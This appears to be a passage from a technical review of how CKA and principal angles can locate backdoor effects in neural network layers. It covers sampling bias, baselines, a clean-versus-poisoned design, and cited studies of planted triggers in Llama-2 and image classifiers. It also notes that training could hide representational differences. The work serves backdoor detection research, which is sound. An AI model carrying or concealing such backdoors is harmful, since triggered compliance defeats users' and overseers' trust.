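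Prompt-space angles are closely related to CKA. Replacing the variances in the third formula for CKA with a weight of 1 for the top *k* components of each batch and 0 for the rest gives the average squared cosine of the prompt-space angles. Kornblith and colleagues discuss SVCCA, a version of CCA that truncates in this way, keeping enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance.

Prompt-space and feature-space angles can differ greatly for the same two batches. When the trigger shifts prompts 1 and 3 in the example, the new third column of the centred batch is a linear combination of the first two. Both prompt-space angles are therefore 0° regardless of the shift's size, while the second feature-space angle approaches 90° as the shift grows.

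Feature-space angles require both batches to use the same coordinates, as is the case for activations from the same layer of the same model. The batches do not need matched rows or equal numbers of prompts, so an investigator can compare separate sets of ordinary and triggered prompts. Any difference in subject matter between the sets will also affect the angles. Measuring the angles between two random halves of the ordinary prompts gives some idea of how much sampling alone contributes, but a difference in subject matter needs a separate control.

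The function for principal angles in SciPy, a scientific library for Python, compares the column spaces of two matrices, which should be *U* and *V*. It is easy to pass *X* and *Y* by mistake, and if they have one prompt per row, the function returns prompt-space angles instead. With fewer prompts than coordinates, these would normally all be 0° whatever the trigger did, just as CCA would give almost any two batches a perfect score.

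### Summarising the angles

With *k* = 5 and 32 layers there are 160 angles to report, and most authors reduce each layer's set to one number. They don't agree on which:

- The first (smallest) angle. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) keeps two principal components for each of two tasks and reports only this angle. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, do the same for the shifts that two kinds of trigger cause in a language model.
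- The largest angle. *Improved Analysis of the Accelerated Noisy Power Method* (2026) explains it as the smallest angle within which every unit vector of one subspace has a neighbour in the other. It is zero only if the two subspaces coincide.
- The average cosine. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages over all the angles between 16-dimensional subspaces in Llama, a language model, and compares the result with 1,000 random pairs.
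- The square root of the sum of the squared angles, called the Grassmann distance. Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, list it with eight other distances, all of them functions of the principal angles.

In most papers, the first principal angle is the smallest, but SciPy returns the angles in descending order.

The smallest angle is the least useful choice for comparing clean and triggered copies of the same prompts. The two batches share their subject matter, so at least one direction is likely to be nearly the same in both, which makes the smallest angle close to 0° whatever else the trigger does. This angle is more useful for testing whether two subspaces have any direction in common, as in the continual-learning paper's comparison of two tasks.

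Ye and Lim also state the theorem that any distance between two *k*-dimensional subspaces must be a function of the principal angles if it depends only on the subspaces' relative position. The full set of angles therefore describes that relative position completely. A single-number summary can lose information, because different sets of angles can share the same largest angle or the same mean.

The principal-angle spread, meaning the largest angle minus the smallest, helps to tell some of these sets apart. It has no standard definition and is not among the distances that Ye and Lim list. It could not be, since it is zero whenever all the angles are equal, including when they are all 90°. The angles in this table are invented to show how the summaries differ:

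| Angles (*k* = 5) | Smallest | Largest | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5°, 8°, 10°, 12°, 75° | 5° | 75° | 22° | 70° |
| 40°, 42°, 45°, 47°, 50° | 40° | 50° | 44.8° | 10° |
| All 90° | 90° | 90° | 90° | 0° |
| All 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |

A spread of 0° therefore means nothing until the reader also knows the mean or the largest angle.

### One large angle or many moderate ones

The pattern in the top row suggests that the trigger has introduced one new direction and left the others nearly unchanged. Suppose the clean batch spans exactly *k* dimensions and the trigger adds a multiple of a single vector *b* to each prompt, with the multiple varying between prompts. The triggered batch then lies in the span of the clean directions and *b*, which has at most *k* + 1 dimensions. Two *k*-dimensional subspaces of that space share at least *k* − 1 dimensions, so at most one principal angle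 can be nonzero. If the trigger adds combinations of *m* vectors, at most *m* angles can be nonzero. Real batches have some variance outside the top *k* components, so the remaining angles will be small instead of exactly zero.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, report this pattern for weights. They fine-tuned a model that answers questions about images, once on clean data and once on poisoned data, and compared the top five directions of the two weight updates. Across six attacks, most angles were below 30° and one was above 70°. They interpret the large angle as a direction that poisoning has diverted from the ordinary task to the backdoor. The singular values, which measure the size of an update in each direction, were almost the same for both updates, so comparing only those values would have missed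 the change. Because the study compared weight updates, it does not show that clean and triggered hidden states would produce the same pattern.

One large angle may also arise because the direction was already component *k* + 1 in the clean batch and the trigger increased its variance just enough to move it into the top *k*. Measuring the clean batch's variance along that direction shows whether this happened.

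Uniformly moderate angles, as in the second row of the table, suggest that the whole subspace has turned. A trigger could cause this by changing how the layer represents every prompt's content, but so could using too few prompts. With 100 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, every estimated direction is a little wrong, so even two samples of clean prompts would have nonzero angles between their subspaces. The angles between random halves of the clean batch are again a useful baseline.

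### Variance and the choice of *k*

Each of the *k* directions counts equally, whether it accounts for 60% of the batch's variance or 1%. If a trigger moved prompts 1 and 2 of the example to a quarter of their original distance from the mean, CKA would fall to 0.471, but both principal angles would be 0° because the prompts would still spread along the same two coordinates. The angles would also be 0° if the trigger swapped the positions of prompts 1 and 3.

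The angles also depend on *k*. In the worked example, *k* = 1 gives a single angle of 33.8° between the leading clean direction and the leading triggered one, while *k* = 2 gives angles of 0° and 48.2°. Adding directions to either subspace can never increase the smallest angle, so a study that reports only that angle can show more overlap simply because it keeps more components.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) encountered this dependence in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, where they tried to remove a backdoor from a language model without weakening its tendency to refuse harmful requests. They compared the backdoor's direction with a single refusal direction and then with a four-dimensional refusal subspace, and found that most of its overlap with the subspace lay outside the single direction. Some increase in overlap is unavoidable, since enlarging a subspace can only bring it closer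 to a fixed vector. For a vector in a random direction, the expected share of its squared length inside a *k*-dimensional subspace is *k*/*d*. Kim and Lee measured shares between 10<sup>−4</sup> and 10<sup>−3</sup> for random two-dimensional subspaces in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, where *k*/*d* is about 0.0005.

A common rule for choosing *k* is to keep enough components to explain a set share of the variance. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) studies how an image network represents two quantities. It keeps one component for the first and two for the second, which captured over 90% of the relevant variance at most stages of training. The rule can likewise give the two batches different numbers of components, which Ye and Lim regard as normal for data with a given level of noise. There are then only as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions,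 and all of them are zero if the larger subspace contains the smaller one. A new direction that the trigger adds to the larger subspace could therefore go unnoticed. Using the same *k* for both batches and at every layer avoids this and makes the curve over depth easier to read.

No rule for choosing *k* is reliable if components *k* and *k* + 1 have nearly equal variance, because a slight change in the data can then swap them. Suppose the trigger shifts prompts 1 and 2 of the example. The triggered batch has variance 8 along the first coordinate, 2 along the second and $c^2$ along the third. At *c* = 1.4, the third coordinate has variance 1.96, slightly less than the second, so the top two components are unchanged and both angles are 0°. At *c* = 1.5, its variance is 2.25, so it replaces the second coordinate in the top two and the second angle becomes 90°. CKA falls only slightly, from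 0.973 to 0.965.

This problem arises only when the gap in variance between components *k* and *k* + 1 is small. If two components within the top *k* have similar variance, their individual directions are unstable, but the subspace they span together is not. The subspace can tilt by an amount roughly proportional to the size of the disturbance divided by the gap after component *k*. It is therefore sensible to choose a *k* with a wide gap after it and to report the angles for neighbouring values too. A result that appears at *k* = 5 but not at *k* = 4 or *k* = 6 is probably an artefact of the cut-off.

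### Centring and the trigger direction

Centring removes a uniform shift, so neither principal angles nor CKA can detect it. If the trigger adds 2 to the third coordinate of all four prompts, the centred batches are identical and both angles are 0°. Without centring, the sums of squares along the three coordinates of the triggered batch are 8, 2 and 16. Its top two directions are then the third and first coordinates, and the angles are 0° and 90°.

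Uncentred angles are still a poor way to find uniform shifts. In the example, both angles stay at 0° until *c* exceeds 0.71, when the second jumps to 90°. A large mean shared by both batches also masks the shift, as it does in uncentred CKA. If that mean has length 10, a perpendicular shift of length 2 tilts it by only 11.3°. Authors should say whether they centred the activations, because "principal component analysis" normally implies centring and "singular value decomposition" does not.

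The trigger direction, $\delta = \bar y - \bar x$, is a better way to find a uniform shift. Backdoor researchers already compute it, but often discard its length. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) takes the difference between the means for correctly classified images and for triggered copies of those images, then scales it to length 1. Kim and colleagues average over the tokens of a language model's responses, remove the part of the difference that lies along the mean for ordinary prompts, and also rescale to length 1. Both groups need only the orientation, one to steer an attack and the other to edit weights. Comparing layers also requires the length, because shifts of 0.1 and 10 in the same direction become the same vector after rescaling.

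The raw length is hard to compare across layers if the hidden states grow with depth. Dividing it by the typical distance of the clean prompts from their mean gives a relative size. In the example that distance is 1.58 (the root mean square), so a uniform shift of 2 has a relative size of 1.26. The ratio can fall at later layers just because the clean prompts have spread out, so the raw length is worth plotting too. The share of the trigger direction inside the clean subspace, $\lVert U^\top \delta\rVert^2 / \lVert \delta\rVert^2$, gives information that neither the length nor the ratio does. It is 0 in the example because the clean prompts do not vary along the third coordinate.

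The length supplements CKA and the principal angles. Each row of the table below describes a different trigger acting on the four prompts. Both batches are centred for CKA and the angles, and *k* = 2.

| What the trigger does | CKA | Principal angles | Length of trigger direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to the third coordinate of all four prompts | 1 | 0°, 0° | 2 |
| Adds 2 for prompts 1 and 3 only | 0.958 | 0°, 48.2° | 1 |
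| Adds 2 for prompt 1 and subtracts 2 for prompt 2 | 0.993 | 0°, 45° | 0 |
| Moves prompts 1 and 2 to a quarter of their distance from the mean | 0.471 | 0°, 0° | 0 |

In the third row, the two shifts cancel in the mean and CKA hardly changes, so only the angles clearly show the trigger, while in the fourth row only CKA shows it clearly.

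## Tests of the two measures where the right answer is known

A similarity score is easiest to judge when the researcher already knows how similar the data are. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, describes two ways to test a score against a known answer. Researchers can construct the data or the models so that the right answer follows from how they were built, as Kornblith and colleagues did when they matched layers across networks with the same architecture. Or they can check whether differences in score accompany differences in the models' predictions. Both kinds of test have revealed errors large enough to hide a trigger's effect or be mistaken for one.

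### Too few prompts inflate CKA

Two batches of unrelated random numbers should score close to 0. Suppose every entry of *X* and *Y* is an independent draw from a standard Gaussian distribution. Each diagonal entry of *K*, a prompt's dot product with itself, is then about *d*. The other entries scatter around zero with a typical size of √*d*. In the numerator of CKA, the *n* diagonal products add up to about *nd*², while the other products have random signs and largely cancel. The denominator contains squares, which cannot cancel, so each table contributes *nd*² from its diagonal and about *n*²*d* from everything else. This gives

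$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2 + n^2 d} = \frac{d}{d+n}.$$

With 50 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, the score is 0.988. Both tables are nearly multiples of the identity matrix, so they match only because each prompt is similar to itself.

Clean and triggered copies of the same prompts are related, but the bias affects them too. Suppose a trigger adds an unrelated random vector to each prompt's hidden state, with the same variance as the hidden state itself. CKA would be 0.5 with unlimited prompts. With *n* prompts, it is about halfway between *d*/(*d* + *n*) and 1:

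| Prompts (*d* = 4,096) | CKA of unrelated batches | CKA when the trigger adds noise (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| 100 | 0.976 | 0.988 |
| 1,000 | 0.804 | 0.902 |
| 10,000 | 0.291 | 0.645 |

Real hidden states are less extreme, because a few directions hold most of their variance. For Gaussian batches with unequal variances $\lambda_i$, the participation ratio, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, replaces *d* in the formula. It roughly counts the directions with substantial variance, and equals *d* when all the variances are equal and 1.47 in the four-prompt batch. If a layer's participation ratio were 20, two unrelated batches of 50 prompts would have a CKA of 0.29. The ratio can change from layer to layer, and the bias changes with it, so CKA could rise or fall with depth for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

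### The debiased estimator

The inflation comes from the diagonals, so the remedy is to leave them out. Kornblith and colleagues adopted a debiased version of CKA in an update to their paper. It sets the diagonal of each table of dot products to zero and then centres the table with slightly altered divisors. For *i* ≠ *j*,

$$\tilde K_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} K_{il} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} K_{lj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{l,m} K_{lm},$$

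and the diagonal stays at zero. The rest of the calculation is the same as before. The score now ranges from −1 to 1, and unrelated batches average about 0.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the standard and debiased versions of centred kernel alignment on random matrices. They compared a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with others that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. The standard score rose with the number of columns, from 0.07 to 0.71 according to an approximation they quote, even though the matrices were unrelated. The debiased score stayed near zero throughout.

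They then compared image networks with brain scans of three people who had looked at the same 720 pictures. Shuffling the scans, so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one, barely lowered standard CKA. Debiased CKA fell to zero on the shuffled scans and was slightly positive on the correctly ordered ones. Only the debiased scores reproduced the established finding that early visual areas match early network layers better than late ones.

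The bias may also have raised some of Usama and Chang's scores for system prompts above their threshold of 0.95, because they used the tokens of one query as rows and probably had far fewer tokens than coordinates.

Debiasing removes the average error but not the random error. For unrelated Gaussian batches of *n* prompts, the debiased score has a standard deviation of about √2/*n*, or 0.03 with 50 prompts. The debiased score also keeps the other properties of CKA, so it doesn't change when the same vector is added to every prompt's activations.

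Prompts must also be varied enough to represent what the model normally processes. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models and checked how many images they needed for a stable score. For linear CKA, 10,000 images were enough, ten from each of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet photograph collection. A version of CKA that responds mainly to close neighbours needed about 30,000. A backdoor experiment may need fewer inputs because it compares one model with itself, often on a narrower range of inputs. However, Kulumba and colleagues used only 100 prompts in most of their experiments.

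### Sampling error in principal angles

Small samples have the opposite effect on principal angles, making batches from the same source look different. If all 4,096 directions have equal variance, the top components of a small batch are essentially random. With *k* = 5, two clean batches would then be about 88° apart, the same as two random subspaces.

A dominant direction helps less than one might expect. Give one direction 100 times the variance of each of the others, and draw two separate batches of 50 clean prompts. A standard approximation from random matrix theory gives the cosine between their leading components as

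$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{1 - d/(n\ell^2)}{1 + d/(n\ell)},$$

where ℓ is the dominant direction's variance relative to the others, here 100. The angle is 57°. It falls to 45° with 100 prompts per batch and 16° with 1,000. The dominant direction is hard to recover because the other 4,095 directions together have about 41 times its variance, and a small sample spreads that variance unevenly.

These angles apply to batches made from different prompts, such as an investigator's separate folders of ordinary and triggered text. Paired batches share most of their sampling error because they contain the same prompts. If the trigger did nothing, the two batches would be identical and every angle would be 0°, even with very few prompts. The angles between random halves of a clean batch therefore tend to overstate the error in a paired comparison, and having only half the prompts in each half adds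 to the overstatement.

### Outliers and partial shifts

A few prompts that respond differently from the rest can dominate CKA. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived how far the score falls when some rows of a batch move together and the others stay where they are. If a fraction ρ of the prompts stays in place and the rest move a distance *c* in the same direction, then as *c* grows

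$$\mathrm{CKA} \to \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert m \rVert^2}{s^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}.$$

Here *m* is the mean clean hidden state of the unshifted prompts, measured from the batch mean, *s* is the root-mean-square distance of the clean prompts from the batch mean, and PR is the participation ratio. For the four-prompt batch with prompts 1 and 3 shifted, the three factors are 1, 0.5 and 1.213. Their product is 0.606, the limit found earlier by direct calculation.

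When only one prompt moves, and it starts at the typical distance *s* from the mean, the limit of CKA is √PR/(*n* − 1), which is 0.05 for 100 prompts and a participation ratio (PR) of 25. CKA gets close to this limit only when the prompt moves a long way. If the prompt moves at right angles to the clean variation, CKA is about 0.92 after a move of 3*s*, 0.65 after 5*s* and 0.25 after 10*s*.

Centring removes whatever the prompts have in common, so moving 99 of 100 prompts has the same effect as moving only the remaining one, which makes CKA sensitive to a backdoor's failures. Suppose a trigger adds the same large vector to every prompt on which the backdoor works and nothing to the others. CKA is 1 at an ASR of 100%, but a single failure among 100 prompts could bring it close to 0. Anyone who finds a low score should therefore recompute it using only the prompts on which the backdoor worked.

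Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect on artificial data and on a trained network. They drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. CKA soon fell below 0.2, although the points within each cube had not moved relative to one another. They then recorded the last hidden layer of an image classifier on 10,000 pictures. A linear classifier could sort these hidden states into the ten picture classes with about 91% accuracy. They shifted the hidden states of one class in a direction that crossed none of the linear classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted sets fell nearly to 0, while the same linear classifier still sorted both with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the hidden state of a single picture also lowered CKA drastically, but over a much longer distance.

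They also changed CKA deliberately, by retraining an image classifier to keep its outputs but alter the similarity between its layers. Its accuracy was 85.9% at the start, 85.5% after they made all the layers look alike and 85.4% after they made them look as different as possible. They also shaped the table of layer similarities into pictures of a Christmas tree and a goblin. An attacker who controls training might be able to hide the difference between clean and triggered prompts in a similar way, though the experiment did not involve triggers. They advise particular caution with models whose training is unknown, and recommend using several measures together.

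Principal angles are also vulnerable to outliers. A single prompt that moves far enough gives the triggered batch a new direction of high variance. This produces one large angle and several small ones, as does a trigger that adds one new direction to many prompts. Leaving out each prompt in turn and recomputing the angles would show whether one prompt is responsible.

### Whether the scores track function

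A measure can also miss a change that matters. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the hidden states of BERT, a language model, starting with those of lowest variance. To test function, they trained a linear classifier to tell positive sentences from negative ones. They counted a deletion as detectable once the measured difference exceeded the difference between two BERT models trained from different random starts.

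At the last layer, CKA did not reach this threshold until 97% of the components had been deleted. By then the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one batch to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, reached the threshold at about 85% deletion, when accuracy was 70%. A weighted version of CCA reached it at about 55% deletion, when accuracy was 75%.

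Ding and colleagues did not test principal angles between subspaces of hidden states, but the result follows from the definition. BERT's hidden states have 768 components, so removing 97% of them leaves about 23. With *k* = 5, the top five would be untouched and every angle would still be 0°. Anyone who relies on a small *k* assumes that the trigger acts through the layer's highest-variance directions or creates a new direction with comparable variance.

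The threshold in this test is somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on how much each measure responds to a different random start. Ding and colleagues therefore also ranked many hidden-state batches by their distance from a reference batch and checked how well this ranking correlated with a ranking by difference in function. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings agreed perfectly.

| What varied | Measure of function | CKA | Procrustes | Weighted CCA |
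|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | Recognising positive sentences | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Random start and number of deleted components | Recognising positive sentences | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Random seed in fine-tuning | Accuracy on sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Random seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy on difficult questions about numbers | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |

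CKA was the best of the three measures at distinguishing layers, which is what most researchers use it for. All three did poorly in the bottom row, where the models differed in how they handled unusual inputs but the hidden states came from ordinary inputs. A backdoor experiment with triggered prompts has an advantage here because it records the hidden states on the inputs that change the behaviour.

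Ding and colleagues suggest using models with planted backdoors to test tools that explain a model's predictions, since a good explanation should reveal the backdoor. Such a model would only partly test CKA or principal angles, because its makers know the trigger and the behaviour but, with ordinary poisoning, do not know which layer connects the two.

### Disagreement with other measures

Unlike CKA, neighbourhood measures depend only on which prompts lie closest together. Neighbourhood overlap is the share of each prompt's nearest neighbours that stay the same from one batch to the other. Information imbalance is based on how each prompt's nearest neighbour in *X* ranks among its neighbours in *Y*. After rescaling, the average rank is near 0 if *X* predicts the neighbours in *Y* and about 1 if *X* is uninformative about them.

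Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, applied these measures to DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. They gave it English sentences and their Italian translations and compared the two sets of hidden states at each layer. The measures gave broadly similar results, with the closest match in the middle of the network. But when the researchers joined the hidden states of a sentence's tokens end to end into one vector, CKA was very high in the first layers, while both neighbourhood measures showed a poor match.

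Sample-size bias is one possible reason, because joining tokens multiplies the number of coordinates but not the number of sentences, which was between 1,000 and 3,000 in this study. Another is that a few large variations unrelated to meaning, such as those due to token position, could dominate CKA. When Acevedo and colleagues shuffled the translations, information imbalance was 1 at every layer, so its low values in the middle layers depended on the correct pairing. But like CKA, neighbourhood measures cannot detect a uniform shift.

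Early layers can also have high CKA without having learned similar features. Davari and colleagues compared an image classifier trained normally with one trained on random labels and one left untrained. CKA between their early layers was high, although the three networks' filters looked completely different.

Even a genuine match between the representations of two inputs in one layer does not guarantee that the model gives the same answer to both. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, gave four models the same questions as text and as speech. They matched stretches of the recording to words in the text, so that corresponding rows of the two batches referred to the same part of the question, and computed linear CKA between layers. In two of the models, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, CKA rose in the middle layers, by 0.09 to 0.13 more than in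 a control with shuffled text positions.

On a set of 1,000 reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 233 correctly only when given text and 107 correctly only when given speech. At each of the last six layers, Hsu and colleagues measured the gap in probability between the correct answer and its closest competitor. The average gap was 0.135 larger with text for the 233 questions and 0.230 larger with speech for the 107. Some difference of this kind was expected, because they had sorted the questions by the model's final answers. But the experiment shows that two inputs can have similar hidden states halfway through a model and still lead to different answers. A high CKA score between clean and triggered prompts is therefore weak evidence that a layer plays no part in the backdoor.

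### Baselines for a backdoor experiment

Random halves of the clean prompts give a baseline for principal angles but not for CKA, which requires matched rows. The halves contain different prompts, so CKA between them would mostly show how high the score is for unrelated rows. A better test of CKA's stability is to compute it between clean and triggered prompts within each half and see whether the two scores agree.

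Repeated random subsets show this variation more fully, provided that no prompt appears twice in the same subset. The usual bootstrap draws prompts with replacement, and each duplicate puts a prompt's dot product with itself back into the off-diagonal part of the table. This brings back some of the bias that the debiased estimator removes.

The main comparison should be with a harmless phrase of the same length in the same position, and preferably with several, because any one phrase might be unusual. With 19 harmless phrases, the trigger would have a one-in-twenty chance of producing the lowest CKA at a given layer even if it were no different from the others. It would be much more likely to do so by chance in at least one of 32 layers. A fair test would compare each phrase's score at each layer with the average for that layer, take the phrase's lowest relative score across all layers, and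 check whether the trigger's is the lowest of all.

A trigger made of rare tokens might disturb the hidden states of even an unpoisoned model. Running the same clean and triggered prompts through an unpoisoned model measures this effect. Ideally that model would have the same starting weights as the poisoned one and the same training data apart from the poison. Someone who plants a backdoor for research can train both models, but an outside investigator may have no matching unpoisoned model.

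### The two-by-two design

A clean and a poisoned model, each run on clean and triggered inputs, give four combinations. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, used them to separate the effect of the trigger text from the effect of the poisoned weights. For each combination, they measured the margin *g*, the model's output score for the attacker's chosen label minus its score for the original label. Writing C or P for the clean or poisoned model, followed by C or T for the clean or triggered input, they split the total change into

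$$g_{PT} - g_{CC} = (g_{CT} - g_{CC}) + (g_{PC} - g_{CC}) + I,$$

where the interaction term is

$$I = (g_{PT} - g_{PC}) - (g_{CT} - g_{CC}).$$

The interaction is the trigger's effect in the poisoned model minus its effect in the clean one. In one experiment, an attacker added a trigger to some of Gemma-2-9B's training examples and changed their labels, and the model then classified news stories. With a natural phrase as the trigger, the margin shifted by 18.7 in total. The phrase alone accounted for 0.5, the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, and the interaction for 18.2, or 97%. The interaction made up 87% of the shift when the trigger was a rare token and 89% when it was a particular sentence style. High percentages are expected because a working backdoor is supposed to need both the trigger and the poisoned weights.

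Zeng and colleagues devised the decomposition for output scores, so applying it to CKA or principal angles is an extension of their method. For CKA, one could take 1 − CKA between clean and triggered prompts at each layer of each model and subtract:

$$I_{\mathrm{CKA}} = \bigl(1 - \mathrm{CKA}_P\bigr) - \bigl(1 - \mathrm{CKA}_C\bigr) = \mathrm{CKA}_C - \mathrm{CKA}_P.$$

The same subtraction works for the largest angle or the mean angle. Each score compares two batches from the same model, so the two models do not need to share coordinates. To include a harmless phrase, one first subtracts its score from the trigger's within each model.

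This difference is harder to interpret than the original interaction. An output margin has a value for each of the four combinations, whereas CKA has a value only for a pair of them. The total therefore does not split into parts that add up, and a percentage like Zeng and colleagues' 97% would be meaningless. CKA and angles also do not grow in proportion to the trigger's effect. Suppose that in the clean model the trigger text shifts prompts 1 and 3 of the four-prompt batch by 2, and that poisoning doubles the shift to 4:

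| | Clean model (*c* = 2) | Poisoned model (*c* = 4) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − CKA | 0.042 | 0.184 | 0.142 |
| Largest principal angle | 48.2° | 65.9° | 17.7° |

Poisoning added exactly as much shift as the text did, but CKA makes its contribution look more than three times as large as the text's, and the angle makes it look about a third as large. The sign of the difference is more reliable than its size, but even the sign can be misleading if the two models have different amounts of variance in the layer.

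The extended design can also be tested where the answer is known. A researcher could train the backdoor into a single layer of a clean model, say layer 12, with every other layer frozen. Before layer 12, the clean and backdoored models would have identical weights and produce identical hidden states for every prompt, so the measured difference between them would have to be exactly zero. If the measure is sensitive to this backdoor, a difference should appear at layer 12 or soon after.

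## Clean and triggered prompts compared layer by layer

The most direct way to apply CKA to a backdoor would be to compare clean and triggered batches at every layer of one language model. Two searches of recent preprints found no study that does this, though one may exist. *Lie Detector* (2025) computes CKA on triggered inputs, but between two models. Usama and Chang compared prompts with and without a system prompt, and Chan and colleagues compared clean text with corrupted text, but neither comparison involved a backdoor.

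### CKA on adversarial images

The closest use of CKA concerns adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly so that an untampered model misclassifies them. In *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers*, Lemarchant, Li and colleagues (2023) aimed to recognise such images from the hidden states of a vision transformer.

They computed CKA between every pair of layers, which gives a table $M$ of similarities within the model. A reference table came from clean photographs. They then computed the same table for random batches of four images, either clean or attacked, and added up the differences:

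$$S_{\mathrm{CKA}} = \sum_{i,j} \left| M^{\mathrm{ref}}_{ij} - M_{ij} \right|.$$

Clean images and their attacked copies enter separate CKA calculations. This design, which Vance and Flynn later used for their heart-rate models, can miss a change that a direct comparison of clean and attacked images would detect. If an attack rearranged the images in the first layer and every later layer preserved the new arrangement, the layers would still resemble one another and $S_{\mathrm{CKA}}$ could stay small.

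Lemarchant and colleagues tested 10,000 ImageNet photographs with three attack methods: C&W, PGD and FGSM. They measured how much the scores for clean and attacked batches overlapped, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions). The overlaps below are for the layers that reacted most in ViT-S/16, a model with 12 blocks.

| Attack | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Overlap with clean scores |
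|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.4% | – |
| C&W | No fixed limit | 24.9% | 0.99 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 6.5% | 0.99 |
| FGSM | 0.062 | 10.6% | 0.93 |

Even 0.93 is poor separation, because two bell curves of equal width overlap that much when their means are only about three quarters of a standard deviation apart. The score also followed the size of the alteration rather than its effect, since PGD reduced accuracy the most but barely changed the score.

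The tiny batches probably contributed to the weak result. With four images and a participation ratio of 20, even unrelated batches would have a CKA of about 0.83, so an attack could lower it only a little. Clean batches of four have the same bias, which makes comparing them with attacked batches fair but still insensitive.

Lemarchant and colleagues recorded hidden states at three points in each block. The states recorded straight after the attention heads changed very little, while those recorded after the MLP changed most, especially around the seventh block. The strongest FGSM attacks also affected the first blocks.

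This profile may not carry over to backdoors. An attacker computes adversarial noise separately for each image, so the noise can push different images in different directions, which lowers CKA. A fixed patch in the corner adds the same pattern to every image, so its effect could be much closer to a uniform shift.

### The critical layer in image classifiers

Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two hidden states, is the more common choice in work on backdoors. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) used it in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* to choose which layer of an image classifier a defender should watch. They tested six attacks, with triggers ranging from a 2-by-2-pixel square to a slight warping of the whole picture. Each trigger made the classifier assign pictures to one target class.

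Jebreel and colleagues compared clean pictures of the target class, such as aeroplanes, with triggered pictures of other things, such as cats, that the model classified as the target class. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of a tenth of the clean target-class pictures in the test set, then measured the cosine between this average and the hidden states in each group. The two groups' cosines differed most at a layer in the second half of the network, which the researchers call the critical layer. This was not always the last layer before the final classification, which earlier defences used. In a network trained on traffic signs, the square trigger had made the two groups similar again by that last layer.

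The trigger may take effect at a layer other than the critical one. Jebreel and colleagues say the gap is wide at the critical layer because the network has begun to represent clean aeroplanes as aeroplanes but does not yet represent triggered cats that way. An ordinary cat would also be far from the aeroplanes at that layer. The trigger's influence is easier to see in the following layers, where the representations of triggered cats move closer to those of aeroplanes. Comparing each triggered cat image with its clean version would separate the trigger's effect from the difference between cats and aeroplanes.

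The distinction matters less for detection. Jebreel and colleagues chose the layer using only clean pictures, by finding the largest rise in their similarity from one layer to the next in the second half of the network. They added up a new picture's cosines at that layer and the two before it, and flagged the picture if the total was more than 2.5 standard deviations below the clean average. On CIFAR-10, this caught 98.1% of triggered pictures and wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean ones. On traffic signs, it caught 100% of triggered pictures, after rounding, and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones.

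### Triggered harmful requests in Llama 2

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, using Llama-2-7B-chat, a 32-layer language model that normally refuses harmful requests. They planted backdoors that made the model comply when a request contained a trigger, such as "BadMagic" or "Current year: 2024". They used 50 harmful requests for training and another 50 for testing.

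They then recorded hidden states at layers 1, 11, 21 and 31 for three groups of prompts: 100 harmless requests, 100 harmful ones and the 50 test requests with the trigger added. They clustered the hidden states and computed the average cosine similarity between groups. At layer 1, harmful requests had similar hidden states with and without the trigger, and both were far from the harmless ones. At layers 11 and 21, the triggered requests had moved towards the harmless group and away from the other harmful requests. At layer 31, the triggered requests were closer on average to the harmless group.

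Including the harmless group helps show whether the trigger makes requests resemble those the model will answer. A single CKA score between the clean and triggered requests could show only that the trigger had rearranged their representations.

Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger misleads the model into processing harmful requests as harmless. The results from the late layers fit a simpler explanation equally well. A model about to comply has to prepare the start of an answer, so its last layers may look alike for all requests it complies with. The change at layer 11 is better evidence for their conclusion because it comes earlier, although four layers are too few to show where between layers 1 and 11 it began.

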